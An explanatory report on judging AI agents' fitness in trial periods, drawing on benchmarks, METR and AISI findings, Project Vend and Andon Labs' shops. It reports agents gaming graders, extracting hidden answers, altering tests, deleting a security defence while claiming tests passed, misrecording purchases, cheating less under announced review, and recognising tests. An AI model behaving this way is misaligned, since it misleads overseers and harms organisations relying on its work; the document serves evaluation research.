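# Trial periods for AI systems: judging fitness for a task when tests can be gamed and self-reports cannot be trusted

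## What is a trial period for an AI system meant to establish?

A trial period for an AI system is a limited time in which the system does its intended task, or a close copy of it, under extra checks before an organisation decides whether to rely on it. The idea comes from employment, where a new worker often serves weeks or months of probation before the job becomes secure. Organisations now face a similar choice about software because AI systems have begun to take on work such as auditing patient records, answering customers and checking bills. If the trial goes well, the next step is *deployment*, the use of the system on real work.

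Most of these systems are agents. An agent combines a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply, with software that lets the model act. The model proposes a step, such as a database search or a payment. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends.

A benchmark cannot settle whether to deploy an agent, because it is a fixed, usually public test of general ability. An organisation needs to know whether the agent and the people overseeing it can together reach the reliability the work requires, and how much oversight that takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this question and tests 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT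 scan. The agent states a confidence with each verdict, and a rule set in advance decides which verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. Working alone, two of the systems were almost level, at 72.8% and 72.5% correct. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. On 500 cases a week, a clinician would have to read 48 more cases with the first system, a difference that cannot be seen in the benchmark scores. Fitness for the task depends on how well such a rule can pick out the answers that are likely to be wrong before anyone has reviewed them.

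In a vendor demonstration the seller chooses the cases, so the buyer learns only that the system can do the task at least sometimes. An open-ended pilot is closer to a trial because it uses real work in the real setting, but it lacks the end date and acceptance criteria that would make it one, so a tool can stay simply because staff have got used to it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends that organisations write the acceptance criteria first, by turning business requirements into measurable conditions.

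### One system, one task, one setting

A trial can establish *task fit*, which is how well a system does one particular job in its real setting. This includes the system's errors and their consequences, its consistency, and whether it hands a case to a person when it should. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a score means little until someone states which claim it supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions.

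Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, illustrate this with a publicly owned rail operator that is considering software to rank job applicants. The people involved want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline staff. They can't learn either from a figure for ranking accuracy. The ranking also decides which applications a busy recruiter sees first, and nobody can observe the effect of that by looking at the model's output. The paper reports no results from this illustrative case, but its recommendation to find out what counts as success and harm in the setting before choosing what to measure seems right.

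The *system* on trial is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly divides an agent into the model, a "harness" that runs the agent's loop and may include approval checkpoints, and a "scaffold" that supplies tools and memory.

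*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of why the division matters. An agent is processing a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm, following a written procedure that treats anything under $50,000 as standard. Company policy now requires the purchasing department to review invoices over $25,000, but nobody has updated the procedure. The supplier database returns a flag marking this supplier for purchasing review, but the agent passes over it because the procedure does not mention the flag. A better model might have stopped at the flag, but correcting the procedure would also have solved the problem with the same model. A test that gave the model an up-to-date procedure would not have revealed the fault.

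Diagnosing a failure like this requires the *trace*, the recorded sequence of a system's messages, tool calls and tool results. Huo and colleagues, who call it a "trajectory", argue that many failures appear only there.

### How a trial can mislead

*Gaming* means scoring well on a measure without having the quality it is meant to measure. A vendor can do it by tuning a product to the test cases. A model can also do it without anyone having planned it. Reid and colleagues point out that training a model against an automatic grader favours behaviour that exploits the grader's weaknesses. *Reward hacking* is when a model satisfies the grader, or the literal goal, in a way its designers did not intend. For example, if a trial measured only the share of faulty invoices caught, a model could get a perfect score by flagging every invoice. Scores can also be too low because of *sandbagging*, which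 means performing below one's real ability in a test. Testers try to counter it with *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability.

A *self-report* is any statement a system generates about its own abilities, actions, reasons or results, from "I am 90% sure" to "I matched all 40 invoices against their orders". The same model produces these statements and the rest of the system's text, and nothing guarantees that they match what happened. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the known weaknesses of language models. A self-report can still be useful, for example when someone has compared a system's stated confidence with the correct answers over many cases. But an agent's unchecked count of its own successes is weak evidence of how often it succeeded.

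Even if the system doesn't game the trial, its results may not carry over to the job. The trial cases may be cleaner than the real ones, the tools may behave differently, or the staff may be more attentive because they know a trial is on. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend a full run in a test environment that mirrors the live one, with checks on the records the agent changed as well as on its answer. Even then, they note, an agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, because language models' output is partly random.

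### The comparison with human probation

Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent might be judged as an apprentice is, with evidence of fitness building up over time. They propose this because conventional risk assessment calls for a full list of what a new system might do, which nobody can write for a broadly capable agent, so many such systems never get past the experimental stage. But human probation also has a weakness, which a study of an Italian bank measured.

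*Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) followed 858 people hired by an Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will during their first 12 weeks, which were a probation period. After that, Italian law gave them some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the developed world. Ichino and Riphahn had weekly records for each person's first year, so they could compare the same people during 12 weeks without job security and 40 weeks with it. They measured the share of working days each person was absent "due to illness".

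The absence rate rose from 0.68% during probation to 1.50% afterwards. Adjusting for season, personal characteristics and differences between branches barely changed either figure. The absolute increase is small, from about 0.4 to about 0.9 days per person over 12 weeks, and no manager watching a single recruit could have noticed it. But a bank that used the probation rate to predict later absence across the whole intake would have expected less than half of what occurred.

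*The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005), a journal article on the same bank, reports that absence jumped when protection began, particularly among men. It argues that absence would have risen gradually if people were simply relaxing as they settled in and learned what their colleagues got away with. The end of probation is therefore the most likely cause, but the later absence was not necessarily idleness. The 2004 paper allows that some recruits may have come to work ill during probation, which would have harmed them and their colleagues, and adds that limiting absence is easier to keep up for three months than for longer. Absence is also only one part of conduct, and the study did not measure the quality of anyone's work.

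A language model has no salary to lose, and nobody can punish it or hold it answerable, so Reid and colleagues concede that an agent's accountability would not match an apprentice's. But even without fear of dismissal, a model will behave differently in the trial than on the job if its behaviour depends on some cue that only the trial contains. The cue might be an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy set of documents. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, or its tendency to reason that it is in one.

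In other ways a tester can do far more with software than an employer can with a recruit. The tester can copy the system, run several candidates on the same case in parallel and clear a system's memory between cases. For example, the tester can give a system the same invoice twenty times, each time as if it were new, and count how often the answer changes. In *replay*, a candidate generates new responses to real past cases, with no effect on the world. In a *silent trial*, or shadow mode, the system works on live cases alongside the existing process, but the organisation doesn't use its output in decisions. Under *staged authority*, the organisation lets the system do more without prior approval as evidence accumulates, much as a good manager does with a trainee.

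A hundred copies of one AI system share the same blind spots, whereas a hundred clerks make different mistakes. Success at one part of a job is also weaker evidence about the neighbouring parts than it would be for a person, because models can be very good at one thing and poor at another that looks no harder. Unlike a clerk who has passed probation, an agent can change overnight if the vendor replaces the model behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) repeats a caveat that evaluation findings are only a "partial assessment" of one model version at one time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, with their strictness depending on its autonomy and the sensitivity of the work.

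### The invoice agent

Suppose a company receives 500 supplier invoices a week. An AI agent compares each one with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, then passes or flags it. A clerk investigates the flagged invoices and decides whether to approve each payment. The company is considering letting the agent approve payments itself.

A company needs separate evidence that an AI system can check invoices and that it can pay them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, lists invoice exception reports among the uses worth piloting and autonomous payment among those to avoid. This advice, given in a decision table, is a judgement rather than a test result, but a company that wants to let an agent make payments autonomously still needs a trial strong enough to justify it.

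For the checking job, fitness means catching faulty invoices without burying the clerk in false alarms, treating the same invoice the same way on different days, and escalating doubtful cases. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. If 10 of the 500 invoices are faulty, an agent that approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the faulty ones. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with an invoice-review task of 60 scored cases, gives 30% of the marks for correct flagging decisions overall and another 30% for the share of faulty invoices caught, because a missed fault is the costly error. The remaining marks are for naming the type of discrepancy and for giving a reason specific enough for a reviewer to act on.

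A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the clerk's time. A missed fault causes a loss only when somebody pays, so a clerk who approves payments still has a chance to catch it. If the agent pays, the clerk loses that chance, and the agent can make new kinds of error. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, tested four models, which it calls Gemini, Grok, Opus and Sol. In five of eight attempts at an equipment-financing task, Opus transferred $32,800 to suppliers when the authorised instalments came to $11,480. Nine other tasks required approval for a particular payment and amount before the agent acted. Among attempts in which the agent went ahead with the action, Gemini broke this rule in 17 of 64, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67. These figures cannot predict the error rate at any particular company, but they show which errors to look for.

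For the invoice agent, the serious errors are paying twice, paying more than the approved amount, paying without approval, paying a fraudster who has sent in new bank details, and damaging the records. In the same financing task, the four models overwrote an existing review note in 31 of 32 combined attempts and lost the fact that supporting documents were already attached, which an auditor would later want to know.

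The agent does not have to be perfect to be worth using, because the present process makes mistakes too. According to CFOtech US's *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP* (2026), a study of more than 400 million invoices at large companies attributed 18% of losses to duplicate payments. It traced many errors to gaps between purchasing, logistics and accounting, outside the accounts-payable (AP) department that pays the bills. Apexanalytix makes money from recovering overpayments, so its figures deserve some caution. If it is right about where errors begin, an agent that sees only the invoice and the order will miss many of the same errors the clerk does. A fair comparison would put the same invoices through both processes and count the money wrongly paid and the staff time used, including time spent correcting the agent. It should also test having the agent flag invoices while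 the clerk keeps approving payments, since that may work better than either alone.

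## Why do good test results often fail to carry over to the job?

A system can do well in a trial without cheating and still do badly at the job, partly because the trial's cases are tidier and its tools are different. The grader may also check only some of the work, customers and colleagues may react in ways the trial didn't include, and small errors may build on one another over weeks.

Good test results can fail to carry over even when the agent hasn't gamed the test. If an agent writes a correct but messy repair to a program, and the test checks only whether the program runs, its score will be too high, though the agent did nothing dishonest. An agent that writes code to recognise the test and return the expected answer has gamed it. A more realistic test would fix the first problem, but an agent that exploits graders may exploit a realistic one too.

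### A grader that checks only part of the work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. An agent writes a code change, or patch, and an automated grader tests it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on whether the people who run such projects would accept the patches that pass.

METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects. They judged 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The automated grader had passed 265 of these patches and failed the other 31, which METR included to check whether the grader was too strict. The grader had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 issues those 31 patches covered, so METR assumed in its main analysis that the maintainers would have rejected every patch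 the grader failed.

Maintainers disagree about style and about how finished a patch must be, so a rejection does not always mean that the patch is bad. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that the maintainers' strictness would not count against the AI patches alone. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

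After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches. But a rough calculation from the two gaps suggests that a gap of about 16 points would remain even if the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of what 47 patches can support.

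Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem at all. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. Objections to style can't explain the whole gap, because the tests also passed patches that didn't fix the problem. Even when METR counted a patch as passing if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models scored only about half as high as they did with the grader.

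The study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. If they did, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is overstated. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better. There is weak evidence that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's, but it largely disappears when METR counts only the models that were the best at their release.

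A company can't correct its own test scores by subtracting 24 points, because the gap depends on what its grading leaves out. The same kind of mistake with the invoice agent would be to check whether each flag was right but not whether the clerk could act on the reason given.

### Cases that are smaller or tidier than the real ones

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR study. Even with an excellent grader, a pass rate on 17-line repairs is poor evidence of how well a system will handle 500-line ones.

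Test results can also fail to carry over because more cases arrive at once on the job than in the test. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run, had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a conference at the request of about 25 *Fortune* journalists. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed the agent. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, then ordered everything the night before. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. A trial that sent the requests one at a time would not have revealed this problem. An invoice trial would have the same flaw if it spread the invoices evenly over the month when most of the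 real ones arrive at the end.

### Missing tools and persistent customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, describes a trial in which an AI agent ran a real shop for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in its San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

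Many of the mistakes came from missing information or tools. Claudius had notes but no proper system for tracking customers. It quoted prices for metal cubes, a craze among the staff, without researching what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Claudius also lost money when Anthropic's staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

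Neither cause explains all of Claudius's behaviour. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind, although it had all the information it needed. Nobody worked out why, overnight on 31 March, it also began presenting itself as human and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer.

Claudius would have done well on a test of finding suppliers, since it tracked down specialist products quickly. But a shopkeeper also has to refuse requests, and Claudius was much worse at this, possibly because its developers had trained it to be helpful.

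### Why nobody can say what fixed the shop

The shop did much better in its second phase. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then Anthropic and Andon Labs had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They had also rewritten the instructions, added a customer database and a web browser, and made the purchase cost of every item visible. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as chief executive, and a third sold custom merchandise. The shop also had new machines in New York and London.

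All this happened in overlapping stages, so the profit figures can't be used to work out how much each change contributed. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes, which is plausible, but their effect wasn't measured. A single figure can also mislead. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

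The customers changed too. Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If that explains much of the improvement, the old problem will return with new customers. Anthropic gave the set-ups from both phases to a new group of customers, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt.

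To learn what worked, the company would have had to change one thing at a time, or run the old and new versions side by side with similar customers. An organisation that only wants to know whether the finished combination is good enough can skip this if it deploys exactly that combination to similar people. If it then drops the database to save money, or swaps the model, it can't expect the same profit.

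### Errors that build on one another

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested an agent in a simulated shop before the office shop existed. It gave the agent $500 and a virtual vending machine, charged it $2 a day, and scored it on its net worth at the end. Another language model wrote the suppliers' emails, and a formula calculated how much customers bought based on the price, the day, the weather and the variety on offer.

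Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the one in the office shop, ended its five simulated runs with an average of $2,218. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. These results suggested that the real shop would make money, though the comparison is loose because the model, the products and the set-up all differed. The simulated customers were only a formula and couldn't ask for discounts, so the simulation could not reveal the weakness that Anthropic's staff found at once.

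The simulation showed how an agent can fail over a long stretch of work. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It sent a helper agent to stock the machine with the missing goods, misread the rules about when the business would fail, and tried to close it. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. The breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

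Even without such spirals, errors accumulate quickly. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. In real work, the success rate can be higher because people catch mistakes, or lower because one mistake makes the next more likely. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent vending benchmark, points out that a seller's decisions keep affecting stock and cash long after an ordinary test would have ended.

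Andon Labs later added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and lengthened the simulation to a full year. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It had promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. Because the score counts only the final balance, keeping the refund is closer to reward hacking than to an ordinary failure to transfer. In an August test with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

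Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. Yet Petersson told *Fortune* in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent running the real machine at Anthropic. He has an interest in that being true, and no person has reached the $63,000 in a reported run. Both claims could still be right, since an office fridge offers far less scope for clever trading than the simulation. In that case, the simulated score would be a poor predictor of performance on the real machine, even when the agent does well.

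### The shops of 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. In mid-April it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini model. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported more than $4,000 of revenue in 14 days. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), based on a visit, reported that by June a screen in the café showed only 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 (about $28,000) it started with. Some of the money presumably went on setting up. Even so, Mona would have passed a two-week trial that measured revenue rather than profit.

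Mona also lacked knowledge that any barista would pick up by looking around the kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs account in which she ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested using an oven, where they would probably have exploded. A written test about running cafés would be unlikely to catch this, because a question would either say whether the café had a stove or not depend on it.

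Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) said that the new model seemed to be doing better and was harder to manipulate than Gemini, which had once agreed to a 99% discount. He conceded that the comparison was messy, because Gemini had run the café during a surge of newspaper coverage and GPT-5.5 took over afterwards. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were the best ones because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never opened at any other time. Records of past work often have gaps like this. In an accounts department, for example, a faulty invoice that nobody noticed looks the same in the records as a good one.

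The store in San Francisco, Andon Market, began in April with a budget of $100,000 and an agent called Luna. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, said that Luna could do each of the basic tasks, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but that turning a profit might need "a strategic element", according to Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store*. An organisation that tested those tasks separately would pass the agent on each one and still have a shop that loses money.

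Luna resisted haggling better than Claudius had. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes a visitor who failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie. Luna had more trouble keeping track of its own decisions over several months. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

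The founders plan to install newer models as they come out, and told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that a future one might make the store profitable. It might, but a newer model isn't always better at a particular job. Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' own simulation.

### What a trial has to copy

A difference between the trial and the job matters if it changes the information the agent receives, the actions it can take, how people respond, or the standard the work must meet. The invoice agent's trial should therefore use real invoices in their real proportions, including bad scans, and cover the month-end rush. The agent should search for purchase orders in the same untidy database it will use on the job. Someone should play a supplier who writes three times to demand payment, and the clerk who will use the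 agent's flags should judge whether they are good enough.

The trial should also let the agent's notes and mistakes carry over from day to day. An invoice wrongly marked as paid on Monday can cause a second error on Thursday, but a tester who clears the agent's memory after every invoice will never see that second error.

It is hard to make a test both realistic and repeatable, because nobody can open a hundred identical cafés. Andon Labs has tried copying a real business, with its full history, and continuing it in simulation. It copied a radio station whose agent, running on Gemini, had played a song associated with Nazi marches when a listener asked for it. Given the same request 25 times each, Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Petersson says that models are much less likely to notice the simulation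 when it starts from real history, especially in the first few exchanges. The method suits single decisions better than months of trading, because the simulated part grows as the run continues and its customers are still imitations.

Other differences probably matter less. Money doesn't have to leave the bank, as long as the balances and payment records change as if it had. The work can run faster than real time if nothing in it depends on waiting for a delivery or a reply. Changing the suppliers' names should be harmless, unless the agent uses them to spot duplicates or the new ones look invented. The company can check by running the same 50 invoices with the real names and with the substitutes, several times each, and comparing what the agent flags.

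## How can a system pass a trial without being fit for the task?

An unfit system can pass even a trial that closely copies the job. The vendor or the buyer may distort the test, the model may satisfy the grader without doing the work, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently than it will on the job. Much of this can happen without any person or model intending to deceive.

### Distorted tests

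A test loses much of its value once the model has seen the answers. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs from which METR drew the patches it showed to maintainers. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recalled a repair down to the line numbers when given only the problem's ID. Models can be exposed to the answers without anyone intending it, because the problems come from public software projects that many developers use as training material.

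OpenAI also reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but the faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Most of these faults make scores too low. For example, one test required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair using any other name failed. But a model that has memorized the original repair may use that name and pass. On another problem, the test required a setting that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Such tests reward memory over skill, and a buyer usually can't check what a model was trained on.

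OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are so weak that an incomplete repair passes. Human engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the 4.1% identified in a review by AI agents in which a researcher made the final judgement. OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it published examples from the first audit that others can check.

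The company with the invoice agent has some protection because its records are private. It loses that protection if it gives the vendor last year's invoices to set up the system and then draws the trial cases from those invoices.

A vendor can also produce a misleading score by trying many versions and reporting the best. Suppose it runs ten versions on the same 50 invoices, and each version would get 80% right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, purely by luck. The effect is smaller for versions of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The vendor may sincerely believe it has found a better version, but on 50 new invoices that version would probably score closer to 80%.

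The version tested may also differ from the version sold. The vendor's engineers might give the agent special instructions for handling the suppliers in the trial, or have it process each invoice five times and keep the most common answer. Neither is dishonest if the company will get the same set-up afterwards. But five attempts cost roughly five times as much as one, so the vendor will have some incentive to switch to a single attempt after the contract is signed.

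Buyers distort tests as well. Suppose the company decided that the agent must catch nine of ten faulty invoices, and it catches seven. A manager who has already promised savings may conclude that two of the missed invoices were too small to matter. That could be sensible, but if the agent had missed two different invoices, the manager could probably have found a reason to excuse those too.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the work

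Suppose the trial counts a discrepancy as resolved when the invoice and the purchase order show the same amount. The company expects the agent to find out which document is wrong, perhaps by writing to the supplier. An agent with permission to edit orders could instead change the order to match the invoice. It would get full marks, and the company would pay the wrong amount whenever the error was in the invoice.

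A model can learn this kind of reward hacking in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts automatically, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If editing the order scores as well as writing to the supplier, and succeeds more often, training will tend to make the model edit the order. This applies whether or not anything in the model resembles a plan to deceive.

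METR (2026) ran into the problem in June, when it tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

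METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave about 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

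The same choice comes up with much simpler scores. If an agent resolves 70 of 100 disputed invoices properly, cheats on 20 and fails on 10, its success rate is 70% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 90% if the tester counts it as success, and 87.5% if the tester leaves out the cases where it cheated. Leaving them out can inflate the rate, because agents may cheat mostly on the hard cases.

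For a company deciding whether to rely on an agent, 70% is the right figure, because the other 30 invoices still need someone's attention. METR had the harder task of estimating how capable the model could be at its most dangerous. Counting cheated tasks as failures could understate that, because the model might also have been able to solve them honestly. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

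Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without breaking set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some runs. According to the news site The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated the most in METR's tests, had a rate of 12.6%, below GPT-5.4. These rates count all attempts, including failed ones, and are probably too low because AISI used another AI model to find the attempts, which may have missed some.

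AISI found no consistent link between a model's ability and how often it attempted to cheat, a term AISI uses without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. It thinks developers' training methods matter a great deal. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also change the rate of cheating.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A set-up mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible. The model kept trying, and ended up running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Researchers now build impossible tasks on purpose, because no correct solution can pass them and so any pass must be a cheat.

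ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, corrupts the tests that come with a programming task so that they contradict the task's description. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), agents commonly altered the tests or wrote the expected answers into their code instead of reporting the contradiction. *SpecGuard* also describes a task that asked for a defence against attackers who hijack a user's login session. The agent removed the line of code that provided the defence and reported that all tests passed.

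*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). No model passed any of the half of the tasks in which the tests contradicted one another. In the other half, ImpossibleBench had changed a single expected answer, and Sonnet passed 39 of 90 (43%) by adding a special rule to its code for that one case.

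These percentages show how often a system cheats when it can't succeed honestly. To predict how often it will cheat at work, a company would also need to know how often it gets stuck. An invoice agent will get stuck fairly often, because some purchase orders are missing and some suppliers don't reply. Sonnet may also have thought the altered test was what the customer really wanted, in which case "cheating" is a harsh word for some of what it did, but the behavior is still a problem for a company that needs working software.

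Ghosh then told Sonnet that an AI reviewer would read everything it did and check for cheating. On the same 60 tasks, the number of cheats fell from 22 to 8. The notice did not affect its success on ordinary, solvable tasks, which was 29 of 30 in both conditions. Ghosh registered the plan before running the study, but it has a single author and covers only one company's models on one kind of programming task. If the effect holds more widely, a trial that announces its checks will make the agent look more honest than it will be on the job, unless the company keeps the notice, and preferably the checks, after the trial.

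### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Ghosh told the model about the review, but a model might also work out for itself that it is being tested. The evidence that models can do this is much stronger than the evidence that they do it unprompted or that their behaviour then changes.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, divided equally between plain conversations and agents using tools. They then asked nine leading models and two people to say which were tests. The score was the probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 meant guessing and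 1 meant perfect separation.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 on the agent transcripts. People did better, scoring 0.996 on the agent transcripts and 0.81 on plain conversations, where the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. The models often picked up on formatting or artificial-looking web pages, and some named the benchmark a transcript came from. They also labeled transcripts as tests too often. That bias could make a trial more accurate, since a model that treats everything as a test has less reason to behave differently in a real one.

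*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence from 2026. It repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, using the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores are not directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts and questions differ.

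Li and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual method. Models judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. The choice of writing model explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, though it should have explained none. The real conversations also came from public sources, which may differ from a company's private work. Neither problem seems large enough to explain scores so far above chance on so many models.

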